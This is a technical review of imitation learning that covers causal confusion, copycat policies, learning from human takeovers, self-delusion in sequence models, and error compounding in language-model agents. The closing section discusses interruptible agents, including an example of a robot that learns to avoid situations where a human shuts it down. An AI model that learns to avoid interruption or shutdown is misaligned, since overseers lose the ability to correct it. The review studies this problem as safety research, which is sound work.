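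De Haan and colleagues use a causal intervention to distinguish the two rules. Cloning estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of each expert action $A$ given an observation $X$. A policy that must act by itself needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of each expert action if somebody *set* the observation to that value. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would ignore the light and keep braking for pedestrians.

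Finding the misleading input from the recordings alone is hard. De Haan and colleagues tried this with MountainCar, a small simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added the expert's previous action to the two inputs that determined its behaviour. The expert's next action shared 0.65 bits of information with this useless input, but only 0.38 bits with one of the two real causes. A common statistical test checks which inputs still carry information once the previous state and action are known. The previous state and action largely determine the current state, so almost none did here (0.01 to 0.03 bits), and the test would have discarded the real causes too.

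### What the benchmarks showed

The main experiments covered MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). In one version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit in the corner of the screen in the games. In the other version, random noise replaced the number and the screen had no digit. Both versions used the same demonstrations and networks.

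Policies without the extra information approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed to catch up. Error on held-out expert data, the usual check during training, did not reveal this difference because it was almost zero for every policy. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit predicted the expert's moves better than the policy that didn't, but played worse.

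De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better), but had more collisions when it drove, averaging 6.5 against 3.4.

### Searching for the right inputs

One remedy is to train policies for many guesses about which inputs matter, and then find out which guess is right.

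1. The method splits the observation into $n$ separate factors. For the Atari games, another network first compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. A single policy network trains on the demonstrations while a random mask hides some of the factors. The network also receives the mask, so it learns a different policy for each of the $2^n$ possible masks. Each mask stands for one candidate causal graph, in which the visible factors cause the expert's action and the hidden ones do not.
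3. The method scores some of the masks. In one variant, an expert gives the right action for states in which the candidate policies disagree most, and a mask scores well if its policy agrees with the expert. In the other variant, each chosen policy runs for a full episode and its score is the total reward.
4. A linear regression estimates how much each factor contributes to the score. This makes the search feasible, because a trial of one mask also gives information about all the masks that share factors with it.

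On MountainCar and Hopper, running the candidate policies for tens of episodes brought performance close to that of the policy without the extra input. In one MountainCar test, the variant that queries the expert used 20 queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries for similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

Querying the expert did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring points. Running the candidate policies helped in all three games.

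This remedy would be hard to use on a real car. With random masks, half of the candidates ignore any given factor, including the pedestrian, and at least some of the candidates have to drive the car. The factors must also be cleanly separated. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a mixture of all three, the reward after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165.

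### Policies that repeat themselves

A policy can also infer the previous action if it sees more than one frame. When a car waits at a red light and then drives off, the expert brakes at every step until the light turns green, then applies the throttle at every step after that. A policy that always repeats the last action gets every step right except the one where the expert switches to the throttle, but it would never leave the junction. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the history reveals the last action.

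Researchers tested whether cloned policies copied earlier actions in six simulated tasks that involved walking, running or reaching. The policies saw the joint positions in the last two frames but no speeds. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the network predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. In Hopper, its error was about an eighth as large for the clone as for the expert. The cloned two-legged walker kept repeating the motion of its right knee until it fell over, and some clones of the running robot never started to move.

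Removing the history from the input isn't a good solution, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The running robot's reward dropped from 820 to −38 when the input was one frame instead of two.

Wen and colleagues instead remove only the part of the history that invites copying. An encoder $E$ turns the two frames into a short code $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ computes the action $a_t$ from it. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the code, and the encoder trains to make this difficult. But the previous action is often a good guide to the next one, so removing every trace of it would do harm. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. It can then gain only from what the code reveals about the previous action *beyond* what the next action already reveals, and only this surplus gets removed. In simplified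 form, the objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t), a_t\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t, a_t), a_{t-1}\big) \;+\; \lambda\,I(e_t),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $I$ is a penalty on the amount of information in the code, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights.

| Average reward | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | Wen and colleagues | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
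|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |

The method uses only the demonstrations, so coming close to DAgger on three of these four tasks is a good result. It helped less on the other two tasks. On the simulated humanoid, it scored 671, compared with the expert's 4,963. Even with 500,000 queries, DAgger scored only 812, so copying can't be the main obstacle there. De Haan and colleagues' mask search scored 474 on Walker2d with 100 interactions, below plain cloning. Wen and colleagues suspect the search failed to separate the factors.

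In Hopper, the adversary alone made the policy about ten times worse at predicting the expert's next action on held-out data, yet the policy's reward rose from 293 to 683. A team that chose between the two policies by validation error would pick the one with the lower reward. But the method did not yet bring a significant improvement with camera images as input.

### Is it really about causes?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that these failures happen but attribute them to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. They argue that feedback makes the shift worse, because each action affects what the policy observes next.

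A state $s$ and an action $a$ are confounded if observing $s$ and setting $s$ lead to different conclusions about $a$, so that $p(a \mid s) \neq p(a \mid do(s))$. This is typically due to a hidden common cause. Spencer and colleagues point out that nothing is hidden in the benchmarks of de Haan and colleagues. With unlimited data covering every state, and a policy flexible enough to represent the expert, cloning would find the right rule.

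In 100 of the 200 exceptional frames in the brake-light example, the light is still off and the driver brakes because somebody is on the road. With enough such frames, a good learner could work out that braking depends on the pedestrian, not the light. A learner with limited data or a limited network relies on the light instead, and its few remaining errors occur exactly when a decision is needed.

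This argument depends heavily on the condition that the data cover every state. If the light came on in the same frame in which the driver brakes, the light and the braking would coincide in every frame of every recording, and a million more hours of the same kind of driving would not separate them. In that case the two explanations would hardly differ in practice, since either way somebody would have to create situations that the expert's own driving never produces.

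Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. If the policy can represent the expert exactly, more data is enough. If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the states that the policy reaches, only further access to the expert helps. The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these two. There, the policy can't represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. If the policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the cloned policy does worse than the expert by at most $\min(TCu\epsilon,\ T^2\epsilon)$, with $T$, $u$ and $\epsilon$ as in the DAgger bounds. For this regime, they propose giving more weight to demonstrations from states that the policy visits often, using a simulator to estimate how often it visits them. Exact weights remove the factor $C$ from the bound without any more queries to the expert.

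| | Causal confusion | Covariate shift with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations of the same kind | Do not help as long as the cue and the cause always occur together | Help if they cover the states the policy reaches and the policy is flexible enough |
| Expert queries | A few suffice, if they reveal which inputs matter | Needed in the policy's own states, but only in the hardest regime |
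| Without an expert | Run the candidates and compare rewards | Reweight the old demonstrations with a simulator |

The evidence does not clearly favour either side. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning with 25 expert trajectories nearly matched the expert on most standard benchmarks, scoring 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on the full version of Walker2d. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues. They got "reasonable results" with stronger optimisation and different networks, though they report no scores in the main text. If a better network is enough to remove the problem, missing causal information did not cause it.

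However, the number of queries was small. Twenty answers from an expert can't cover MountainCar's states, but they can show which of three inputs to ignore. This suggests that knowing the causes reduces the data needed, even where enough data would also work.

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) found that 100 trajectories with corrections improved robot policies more than 100 additional demonstrations did. In a simulated task with a fridge and a radio, a person decided when to take over and a planning program supplied the corrective motions. The demonstrations lowered the success rate from 40% to 30%, while the corrections raised it to 90%. On a real robot that prepared breakfast bowls, the demonstrations alone raised the success rate from 4% to 76%, and the corrections raised it to 96%. Both explanations fit these results. The corrections come from states the policy reached by itself,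 where a misleading cue and the real cause are less likely to occur together.

Both sides agree that causes the policy can't observe are a problem for cloning. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driver who reacts to a honk that the car's sensors don't register. Spencer and colleagues grant that cloning would fail in such cases even with unlimited data. The two sides may also disagree partly because they describe the problem differently. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both sides' examples in one framework by modelling the misleading correlation as if a hidden confounder had produced it.

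### A shortcut that more data does not remove

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that involves takeovers directly. The method leaves a large pretrained policy unchanged and trains a small network, the residual head, to add a correction to its actions. The training data come from takeovers, during which the system records both the operator's action, $a_h$, and the action the policy would have taken, $a_b$. The head learns to predict the difference, $a_h - a_b$.

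It seems natural to show the head the proposal it is supposed to correct, but this defeats the purpose. If $\Delta$ is the head's output, its error is

$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h .$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that tries to reproduce the operator's whole action. So if the proposal is among the head's inputs, learning the correction is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. Suppose the large model proposes moving a plug 10 millimetres to the right, and the operator moves it 7. The head can predict the correction by working out the 7 from the camera images and subtracting whatever the model proposed. Adding this correction to the proposal then gives 7 for any proposal, so the large model's knowledge has no effect on the final action. The two learning problems are equivalent for every training set and loss function, so collecting more takeovers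 does not change this.

The solution is to give the head only the length of the proposed step, not the full proposal. Guo and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where a robot places a soft thermal pad on a target.

| Setting | Success rate | Overlap of pad and target |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a head that does not see the proposal | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| With a head that sees the proposal | 40.0% | 50.9% |

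In many of the failures in the last row, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. The percentages are consistent with 40 runs per setting, so the gap between 95% and 40% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 57.5% and 40% could be due to chance, and the overlap even improved, so it is less certain that the confused head was worse than no head at all.

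Guo and colleagues present this as causal confusion that no amount of data can fix. They are right about the shortcut, but not necessarily about the damage it does. With a large enough head and enough takeovers, cloning the operator from scratch would work well, even though the large model's proposal cancels out. Guo and colleagues themselves attribute the failure to a lightweight head with only a handful of takeovers to learn from, which is the kind of explanation Spencer and colleagues prefer. The large model also computes its proposal from images that the head sees. If the proposal depends only on what the head sees, an unlimited head could reconstruct it and find the same shortcut. Withholding the proposal works because a small head can't reconstruct it.

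### Traces of a takeover as misleading cues

Takeovers can leave visible traces, and a policy could wrongly learn to use them as cues to act. Suppose the operator of the robot with the slipping mug holds down a button to take over. The arm stops for half a second and jerks slightly as control passes to the operator. A small amber light comes on at the robot's base, in view of the camera. Then the operator lowers the arm and opens the gripper.

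HG-DAgger would train on the original demonstrations, in which the amber light is always off, and on the 30 corrections, in which it is always on. The rule "lower the arm and let go when the light is on" fits these data perfectly. The mug's tilt, the real reason to let go, may fit less well because it is slight at first and the gripper sometimes hides it. When the robot works alone, the light never comes on, so the robot keeps lifting while the mug slips.

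| Trace | In the training data | When the policy works alone | Predicted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode light | On during every correction | Never on | The policy does not recover |
| Stalled arm | Just before every recovery | Also happens for harmless reasons | The policy puts down a mug it is holding well |
| Jerk | At every handover | Rare, for example after a bump | The policy recovers after bumps, but not after slips |

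The stall and the jerk are realistic. In *PAKT* (2026), a robot system that learns from corrections, holding a button pauses the policy, and the controller resets its target to the arm's measured position to reduce the jerk. *ReDex* (2026), which lets a person correct single fingers of a robot hand, warns that the fingers can move abruptly if the policy's continuation doesn't match the corrected segment. Policies also learn to pause. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes cloned policies that often stop moving at delicate points where the expert's data contain small actions. If the training data include the operator's hesitation at the start of a takeover, a policy that sees its own history could learn to stay still because it was still a moment ago.

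No published experiment seems to test whether policies learn to rely on such traces in takeover data, so the mistakes in the table are predictions. *KineDex* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest measurement. Operators guided a robot hand with their own hands, so the camera also recorded their bodies. When trained on these images, the robot failed in all 20 trials of each of nine tasks. After software painted the person out of the images, the robot succeeded in 9 to 20 of the 20 trials, depending on the task.

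This shows that a trace of human control can ruin a policy, but probably not through causal confusion. The operator was present throughout the demonstrations, so the operator's presence did not predict which action was taken. The images at test time looked different from anything in the training data, which is also how Zhang and colleagues explain the failure. An amber light that is on during both the original demonstrations and the corrections would cause the same mismatch. A light that is on only during corrections could cause both this mismatch and causal confusion.

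Good hardware can remove some of the traces. In Ai and colleagues' system, the operator steers with small motorised copies of the robot's arms. These copies follow the policy's commands while it is in control, so they are already in nearly the right position when the operator touches a grip to take over. The policies reached at least 90% autonomous success on all eight tasks, so any remaining traces can't have done much harm. However, Ai and colleagues did not compare smooth with abrupt takeovers. Their diffusion policies also learn from sequences that start under human control and may continue past the handover, so the policies can still copy the transition.

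A team could test this directly with little effort by training one policy on the original images and another with the light masked, then comparing how often each recovers from a slip without help. The team could also switch the light on by hand while the robot is safely carrying a mug under the first policy. If the robot puts the mug down, the light has become a cause of its behaviour.

### Showing the policy where to look

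Masking the light is easy once somebody suspects it, but some recent methods try to get the same effect without anyone having to identify the misleading inputs first. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) record where the expert looks while demonstrating. During training, an extra loss term pushes the network's activity towards the parts of the image the expert looked at. The eye tracker isn't needed after training.

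They tested this on 15 Atari games with the previous action displayed on the screen as a digit, as in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. Scores averaged 27% higher than with plain cloning. Without the digit, the gain was 13%. In the driving simulator CARLA, the driving score improved by about 8% on both familiar and new routes.

Training with gaze data recovered only part of the lost score. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the digit on the screen still scored lower than plain cloning without the digit. In UpNDown, gaze raised the score with the digit only from 4,270 to 4,274, while plain cloning without the digit scored 5,662. For takeovers, gaze might help with the mode light, since an operator who is saving a mug presumably looks at the mug. It is less promising for the stall and the jerk, which are patterns over time. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method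 is not designed for the copycat problem.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) asks human teachers to show and explain the reasons for their actions. They attach markers to the objects that matter and say what they are doing, and the robot uses both to filter its camera images. In the paper's example, a cup always stands next to a bowl during the demonstrations, and robots trained by other methods can learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl. Dai and colleagues report that robots trained with *CIVIL* did better than these alternatives, especially in new scenes. If an operator said "the mug is slipping" when taking over, the log would contain the reason for the takeover, which would help the policy in the same way.

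## When a model cannot tell whose actions it is copying

A model that sees its own past actions may repeat them, as in the copycat problem, and may also draw false conclusions from them. If the human behind the training data knew something that the record doesn't show, the human's actions partly reveal it, so a model trained on the record learns to use past actions as clues. When the model later acts by itself, it also uses its own actions as clues, even though it chose them without that knowledge.

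Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. They studied sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models work this way, as do robot policies that take in a history of observations and actions. In an unlabelled takeover log, one of the hidden facts is who was in control.

### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include the arrangement.

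This model is a perfect predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert has opened box 1, it gives a prize a probability of 100%, which is correct because the expert opens box 1 only if the prize is there.

Now the model has to choose a box. It has nothing to go on, so it picks one at random, say box 1. The same calculation again predicts a prize with certainty, but the real chance is 50%. If $\theta$ is the box with the prize and $a$ is the box the model opens, the two calculations are

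$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1,$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

They differ only in the last factor. Conditioning on an action treats it as an observation, so it changes the belief about the hidden fact. Setting the action by causal intervention leaves that belief unchanged, and only the action's consequences can then change it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe this in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* as the difference between seeing and doing. Seeing a driver brake hard suggests that something is on the road, but pressing the pedal at random gives no evidence of that.

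Feedback does not necessarily correct the mistake over time. Ortega and colleagues tested this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with arm 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own action, the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, because an expert would have had a reason to pull it. If it treats the action as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%.

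In two of the three runs with conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. In all three runs with interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs are only an illustration, but the effect is systematic, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong arm will pull it 60% of the time, as the expert would. On average, the action in each pull raises the log-odds of the wrong arm over the best one by 0.90, and the reward lowers them by only 0.38, so the false belief grows.

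### Teaching with the learner's own actions in the history

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is called counterfactual teaching:

1. The expert learns the hidden fact, and the learner does not.
2. The learner predicts the expert's next action and samples an action from its own prediction. The system executes the sampled action and adds it to the history.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done at this point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action.
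4. The learner also predicts each observation, and its loss there depends on what actually happened.

The actions in the history are now the learner's guesses, so they contain no information about the hidden fact beyond what the observations show. A network that fits these data well therefore stops using past actions as clues to that fact. It learns the expert's next action given $do(\text{past actions})$ without anyone having to write down a causal model.

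This closely resembles DAgger, but it asks a live expert for a different reason. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets closer to predicting the expert exactly. But when a fact is hidden from the learner, cloning stays biased no matter how large the network and dataset are.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the live expert. If the learner opens box 2 where the expert in the recording opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the expert made that recording when the prize was in box 2.

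The problem is small when the observations reveal the hidden fact. If the boxes were made of glass, conditioning and intervening would lead to the same prediction. Similarly, a robot whose cameras show everything the operator can see has few opportunities for self-delusion about the scene, although it could still be wrong about who was acting.

### When the hidden fact is who was in control

Suppose a team pools its logged runs without controller labels. A human controlled 80% of the runs and an older policy 20%. The human makes an error on 2% of steps and the older policy on 20%. For simplicity, assume that control never changes during a run and that errors are independent. A new model learns by behavioural cloning to predict the next action from the history, and it fits the data perfectly.

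The model then acts alone and makes an error. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the older policy is in control becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.040}{0.056} = 0.71.$$

After a second error, the probability becomes 0.0080 / 0.00832, or 0.96. The model imitates the controller it infers, so its own chance of an error changes with this probability.

| History so far | Belief in the older policy | Next error, no label | Next error, past actions as interventions | Next error, label set to "human" |
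|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2% |
| One error | 71% | 14.9% | 5.6% | 2% |
| Two errors | 96% | 19.3% | 5.6% | 2% |

After two errors, the model is almost as unreliable as the older policy. Each error raises the odds on the older policy tenfold, while each correct action lowers them by only 18%, so the model needs 12 correct actions to recover from one error.

This slide does not raise the model's average error rate. When it conditions on its own past actions, the model reproduces the mixture it learned from. About 80% of long runs settle at the human's error rate and 20% at the older policy's, for an overall average of 5.6%. Treating past actions as interventions prevents the slide, but it also keeps the model from settling into the human's behavior, so every run has an error rate of 5.6%. Over ten steps, 68% of runs would be free of errors with conditioning,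 compared with 56% with interventions.

The main damage comes from errors unrelated to who is in control. Suppose a smudge on the camera lens causes two errors, and somebody then wipes the lens clean. The model would still have an error rate of 19.3%, and it would need 23 correct actions in a row to get back to 5.6%.

Takeovers change these probabilities because an error can also signal that a human is about to take over. If a human takes over after half of the older policy's errors and then keeps control, the model's chance of another error is 8.4% after the first error and 9.6% after the second. If the human takes over after every error, the chance of another error after the first drops to 2%. Logs with prompt takeovers therefore partly protect against the slide into repeated errors, unlike logs that pool whole runs by good and bad controllers.

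#### Labels and retraining

The last column of the table shows the effect of a controller label. During training, the model receives an extra input that gives the controller at each step. At run time, the engineers set this input to "human". The history then has no bearing on who is in control, and the model makes errors at the human's rate of 2%. (Some robot models use a similar input to mark how good an action was.)

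In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) extended the theory of self-delusion from hidden facts about the world to the hidden identity of the agent. They found that a model trained on many agents can become too cautious, because it acts as if a less competent agent will make its later choices. Retraining can help even when the data doesn't label who took each action.

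In one card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players who won, only a third started with a diamond, because most players who did so picked a heart later and lost. A model that imitates these winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow that diamond with two more and win.

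If the model retrains on its own winning games, this share rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, and they confirmed the improvement with small networks on simple games. A robot would have to complete its retraining runs without human help. If a human rescues some of them, the successful runs again contain actions from two controllers.

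A controller label also has limits. It marks an action as human but doesn't record what the human knew, so a model conditioned to imitate the expert with the two boxes would still predict a prize in whichever box it opened. If one operator is careful and another is careless, the same slide can happen between them because both are labeled "human". And where people took over mainly in dangerous moments, the model may associate "human" with danger, so a robot given that label could brake or back away on a clear road.

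The 2% figure also assumes perfect learning. In the pooled runs, few histories combine the label "human" with several recent errors, so a real network would have to extrapolate. Takeover logs have less of this problem because they contain many human actions right after the policy's errors.

### When access to the expert repairs the problem

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, worked out when a learner can succeed despite a hidden fact. Their theory covers facts that stay fixed for a whole episode, such as a target speed that only the expert knows. Its two main conditions are that the history eventually reveals the fact and that the expert can recover from the learner's early mistakes with only a limited loss of performance.

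Under these conditions, a method that trains on the learner's own runs can match the expert's average performance over a long enough episode. DAgger does this by querying the expert, while other methods compare the learner's runs with the demonstrations instead. If $\epsilon$ is the error that remains late in the episode and $H$ is the performance lost in recovering from a mistake, DAgger's average shortfall is at most $\epsilon H$. The bound for cloning is the sum of the errors at all steps, so it always includes early mistakes. Cloning typically leads to latching, in which the learner keeps repeating its first choice. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that offline fixes for the copycat problem can have strong guarantees.

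They tested this first on a five-armed bandit with noisy feedback, running 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each setting. The learner that treated its past actions as interventions matched the expert unless the feedback was pure noise. The learner that conditioned on them matched the expert in some settings and latched in others, with a sharp boundary between the two. When it latched, it was right in only a fifth of the episodes, no better than guessing. The slot-machine arithmetic helps explain the boundary, which depends on whether the actions or the feedback count for more. Actions are weaker clues when the expert makes more errors, and the conditioning learner did succeed in more settings with such an expert. Both learners were Bayesian formulas, so this experiment tests the theory's arithmetic and not the training of a network.

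The other experiments trained networks on two simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. On HalfCheetah, the learner received only a signal that it was too fast or too slow. On Ant, the target speed appeared after 200 steps. Cloning used 25 demonstrations, and DAgger added nine rounds of new runs with expert labels to the same 25. Each method had one version that received only the present state and one that also received the last few states and actions.

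Adding the history made cloning worse on both robots. It did not cause a sharp decline with DAgger, whose predictions of the expert's actions eventually improved. The gap between the two methods is weak evidence because DAgger had far more labelled data. The effect of history within each method is better evidence because the data collection was the same, but each setting had only four training runs.

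Takeovers provide less of this repair than DAgger does. In DAgger, the expert labels every step while the learner's own actions fill the history. After a takeover, the human's executed actions enter the history instead. If the history covers five steps, it no longer contains any of the policy's actions five steps after the takeover, and the rest of the correction is an ordinary demonstration.

### Language-model agents that see their own errors

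A language-model agent writes a command or an answer, reads the result, and receives the growing transcript as input for its next turn. Its mistakes therefore stay in its input much longer than a robot's do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning. The model starts with a list of words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total.

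The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later answers count as wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

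The hidden-controller calculation predicts this pattern. Simple copying explains it less well, because each turn requires a new number. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue a transcript in the most likely way and drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

However, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards them for solving the task instead of continuing the text, or because the system removes their earlier reasoning from the transcript. Showing non-reasoning models only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues estimated that 20% to 48% of failures in three more realistic agent benchmarks resembled this effect. They classified the failed runs by reading annotations, so the figures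 are rough.

#### Copying as a rival explanation

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) wrote a failed tool call into the transcripts of six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The call was an altered version of the correct one, not a mistake the model had made itself. The probability of the failed call, among four candidates, rose from 6% without this record in the transcript to 54% with it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect, while the error message made little difference.

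This looks more like copying than a judgement that the author is weak, since such a judgement should depend most on learning that the call failed. But Gumaan measured only whether the model would repeat the same call, not whether other errors became more likely. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. When the models made their own calls, deleting a failed attempt increased exact repeats, because the model then received the same input that had produced the error. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) also found that small code models often produced nearly the same program after seeing their failed one. For these models, drawing a fresh sample without showing the failed program generally worked at least as well as having the model reflect on its failure.

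Larger models have a similar weakness. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answers appeared as the model's own and by 39% when a user suggested them. The similar drops suggest that the models were not drawing conclusions about their own competence, because in that case a user's mistakes should have done less harm than their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so reasoning does not protect against every form of the problem.

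Chat transcripts already contain a kind of controller label, a marker for whether the user or the model wrote each message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors under either marker and tested 14 models that do not reason before answering. On average, accuracy was 64.5% lower when the error was marked as the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not do so without the added word.

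This fits the idea that a model accepts its own text as evidence and examines a user's text more critically. But the errors differed in position as well as label. The model's own error was in an answer it was still writing, while the user's error came before a new reply, and Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of authorship and position. In the experiments by Nam and colleagues, both kinds of error came before a new reply, which may be why authorship mattered so little there.

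These experiments show clearly that errors in a transcript can cause more errors, but not that a model infers that the author is weak and then imitates that author. Sinha and colleagues' results fit that account best, but none of the experiments trained a model on a known mixture of good and bad authors, the situation that the hidden-controller calculation describes.

The proposed remedy has more direct support. Nam and colleagues put wrong answers in the conversation during training and rewarded small models for giving the right one, which is close to counterfactual teaching. When the conversation contained earlier mistakes, accuracy was 43% higher on average than after the same reinforcement learning without the added errors. However, the training did not reliably help the models correct their own mistakes.

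### Training on transcripts with two authors

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained on mixed transcripts in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. A student model starts to fix a software bug, and at a random turn a stronger expert model takes over and finishes. The expert receives the student's history without being told that another model produced it. Only transcripts whose final code passes all tests enter the training set. By default, the student learns only from the expert's steps, as in HG-DAgger, but its own earlier steps stay in the input.

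| Share of bugs fixed | Before training | Expert's steps only | Both models' steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter student | 31.2% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 13.3% | 17% | 17% |

Also training the larger student on its own steps cancelled almost all of the gain, even though every transcript ended in success. The difference was about 41 of 500 bugs, which is hard to explain by chance in the test alone. The smaller student, which took a different version of the test, showed no difference, and Lauffer and colleagues do not explain why.

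The result confirms that a successful outcome does not make every step worth copying. It is weaker evidence for self-delusion, because ordinary imitation of the student's weaker steps would produce the same loss. A comparison with a third model, trained on both authors' steps with each step labeled by author, would show whether the loss comes from the student's steps themselves or from not knowing who took them.

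*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) follows counterfactual teaching more closely, because it adapts DAgger to language-model agents. The teacher labels every turn, including the ones the student took.

In both systems, the expert is another model. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected 400 web-browsing sessions with more than 4,200 interleaved human and agent actions. They used the sessions to predict when a user would step in, but did not test whether an agent trained on such sessions would confuse human actions with agent actions.

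## Override experiments: which learners come to count on a human rescue

A human who takes over changes the outcomes that reinforcement learning trains on. Some learning rules let this change affect the policy and others don't, even when they train on the same data.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked when a learner ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, so it should go outside. But it rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors to keep it dry, and the robot earns nothing. This lowers the average value of a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, which the human didn't intend.

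Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs can introduce a bias of its own. In the example of the hundred mug attempts, deleting them would remove 30 of the 40 bad grasps, so the policy would seem to succeed in 60 of 70 attempts.

They instead treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. If $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi^{H}$ the one the human imposes, the robot acts according to

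$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{H}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

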